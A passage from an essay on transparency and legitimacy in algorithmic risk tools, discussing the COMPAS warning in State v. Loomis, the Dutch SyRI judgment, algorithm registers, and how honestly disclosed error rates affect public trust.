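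- Northpointe treats its method as secret, so the judge cannot see how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
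- Northpointe developed the tool for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The court expected this information to help judges weigh the score appropriately, and it wanted the list kept up to date. For example, if someone validated the tool in Wisconsin, the report could describe the results.

The main criticism is that the list does not help a judge decide how much weight to give the score. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, argues that encouraging scepticism is of little use without information on how strong the criticisms are. Suppose 60% of defendants with a certain score reoffend in the national sample. The caution about validation would be the same whether the figure for Wisconsin were 58%, in which case a judge could safely ignore the caution, or 35%, in which case the judge should discount the score heavily.

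The caution about minority offenders has a similar gap. According to the Harvard comment, an analysis found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. The court discussed this analysis, which Northpointe disputed, but the warning to judges includes neither the figures nor the dispute. Of the six parts of a usable limitation statement, the list includes the conditions and an affected group but omits the size of the errors. It gives better guidance on what the reader should do, because it comes with limits on how judges may use the score.

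The comment also argues that judges face pressure to use such tools, and that a number can pull their decisions towards it even when they doubt it. It predicts from general research that the warning will probably be ineffective, but does not report a test on judges. Loomis's own case gives this prediction some support. His report already included a caution that the scores were not meant to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. However, the judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without them, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that they had carried little or no weight.

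Justice Shirley Abrahamson, a member of that court, doubted whether the justices themselves understood COMPAS. She wrote in a separate opinion that they had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and received few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief. Abrahamson would have required judges to assess the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case. This rule would make it harder for judges to acknowledge a warning and then ignore it, but a judge who did not understand the tool could still copy a standard paragraph.

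Warning the judge is a poor substitute for letting the defendant examine the score. Citron's *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing* points out that Loomis and his lawyers knew about the score but not how the company had produced it. The law review article *Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the court's "warning labels" failed to protect his right to due process.

Requiring judges to give independent reasons offers more protection than a warning does, much like the rule on independent evidence that Detroit adopted after the arrest of Robert Williams. A higher court can check whether the judge gave other reasons, but it cannot see how much doubt a warning created. This check is still weaker than Detroit's, because a judge can nearly always cite the seriousness of the crime.

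### SyRI and public registers

A Dutch court was less willing to accept a secret model. Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) combined records from different public bodies to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It added points for signs of risk, such as two people who claimed to live apart but seemed to share an address. If a case's total reached a set threshold, it became a potential hit and could lead to a risk report on the person.

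The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that fighting fraud was a compelling purpose and that the law limited which data the system could use and how long officials could keep the reports. But it found these safeguards insufficient under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The risk model, its indicators and the data used in each project were secret. In court, the government gave examples of suspicious patterns but did not explain what objectively verifiable information they were based on.

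The Hague District Court called the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and declared that the legislation had no binding effect, according to its summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. University of Antwerp researchers see the main lesson in the judgment's phrase "transparency in the interest of verifiability". According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

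The Dutch and American courts applied different laws, but the people affected were also in different positions. Loomis had his scores and the answers behind them, and could dispute them before a judge. Someone whom SyRI flagged might never find out. The law did not require officials to tell people about a risk report. The report could stay on file for two years, and the police could request it. Training the officials who read the reports would not have solved this problem, because the person affected would still have had nothing to check or contest.

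The government announced the start of each SyRI project in its official gazette, but readers could not learn from the announcement whether the project had produced a report about them. Public registers of algorithms, such as those of Amsterdam, Helsinki and the Dutch and UK governments, can likewise list a tool without showing whether it was used in a particular person's case. A parent is unlikely to search a register for a tool they have never heard of, so the agency would have to mention the tool in its letter about the decision and explain where to find the register entry.

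A register may be more useful to journalists, councillors and campaign groups, who can question a system on behalf of everyone it affects. Civil society groups and two individuals brought the SyRI case, and a trade union confederation joined them. But a register provides accountability only if somebody uses it to obtain a change. Counting entries or visitors doesn't measure this, but a city could record how many complaints, council questions and court cases cited an entry, and how many of those led the city to correct or withdraw a system.

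### When honesty costs trust

Perceived and rightful legitimacy can differ most when an agency is honest about its errors. Suppose two counties use the same child-protection tool and make equally good decisions with it. The first has an outside panel review a random sample of decisions and publishes an error rate of 30%. The second reviews only its simplest cases and publishes a rate of 10%. If the public reacted as Waldman and Martin's participants did, perceived legitimacy would average 17.7 for the second county and −9.2 for the first.

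Yet families in the first county are better off, because they know that mistakes are common and that an appeal may be worthwhile. A manager who judged the two counties by opinion surveys would reward the one that had looked less carefully. The Hague District Court did not base its SyRI ruling on public opinion. The claimants had pointed out that attitudes to SyRI were negative or at least reserved. The court still found a pressing need to fight fraud, but it struck down the legislation because the safeguards were inadequate.

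An agency could reply that trust has value of its own. Parents who distrust it may avoid asking for help, which could put children at risk. This is a good reason to explain errors carefully and correct them quickly. It does not justify a flattering figure, because the reassurance would harm families who received wrong decisions and do not know that they should appeal.

An agency that discloses its system's limitations might lose less legitimacy if it offers a remedy with each disclosure. A letter to a family could say that the agency used a risk score, that such scores are less reliable for families who moved within the past 12 months, and that a named reviewer will reconsider the decision on request. This approach is promising because Martin and Waldman found that an appeal softened the effect of a bad outcome, but they did not test an appeal combined with an admission of error.

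A survey experiment could test the letter with and without the limitation, and with and without the reviewer. It could also test training by telling some participants that all caseworkers had completed a course, others that the course had been shown to reduce mistakes, and others that it had made no difference. If the first group trusted the agency as much as the second, they would be crediting the course with a benefit they had seen no evidence for. The agency would also need to follow real cases to find out whether families with wrong decisions were more likely to appeal after receiving the fuller letter, and whether they won.
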